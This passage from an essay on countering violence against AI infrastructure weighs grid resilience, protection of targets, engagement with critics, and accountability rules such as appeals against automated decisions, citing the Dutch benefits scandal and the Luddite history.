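Lubrano recommends understanding the threat better, making infrastructure more resilient, protecting people who might become targets, and engaging with peaceful critics while containing violent networks. Better records are needed to tell whether any other measure works, though they would not stop an attack by themselves.

The case for resilient infrastructure is the strongest because it does not depend on knowing why people attack. The fire in Berlin caused such a wide blackout because too much depended on a few cables. A second route would limit the damage from arson, storms or foreign sabotage without requiring police to watch anyone. The difficulty is the cost of building and maintaining lines that utilities would rarely need.

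Protecting individuals helps the people who receive it, but companies can pay for guards and towns usually cannot. If Veilleux-Lepage is right that attackers switch to easier targets, protecting only executives would shift some of the danger to councillors and researchers. Lubrano wants businesses, universities and government agencies to share intelligence about threats, which could help a small town. It could also spread a company's suspicions about a peaceful critic to every police force in the region, so rules on what they may share are equally important.

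The studies of Israel and of closed channels, and Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements, support engaging with critics, though none of them concerns AI. But engagement requires few resources and is worthwhile even if it prevents no violence, because many of the complaints are justified.

In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage says he wants governments to respond through "governance rather than enforcement". Small Wars Journal quotes his conclusion that closing the accountability gap is a counterterrorism measure, because it would leave fewer people with grievances that no institution could address. This could mean making a named official answer for each automated decision and letting anyone harmed by one appeal.

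The Netherlands shows both why such rules are needed and how politics can partly make up for their absence. Dutch tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm that scored people for risk, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Some lost their homes. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed the false accusations, and in January 2021 the government resigned and promised compensation. Little violence followed, which fits the theory, but one case cannot show that accountability was the reason.

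His historical evidence is weaker. He suggests that violence over mechanisation declined where governments eventually introduced regulation and welfare, but concedes that the record is contested. In England, troops, arrests and hangings had ended most Luddite attacks by early 1813, and the army put down the Swing riots of 1830. Parliament passed its first effective factory law later, in 1833.

Presenting good regulation as counterterrorism could reward violence. If a council cancelled a data centre after a shooting to calm people down, it would teach others that shooting works. Officials can avoid this by creating appeals and hearings because residents deserve them, and by not changing their timetable after an attack.

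Governance also cannot replace enforcement in the short term. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that laws and regulators take years to catch up with AI. A right of appeal introduced in 2028 may prevent some future attacks, but it will not stop someone already preparing one.
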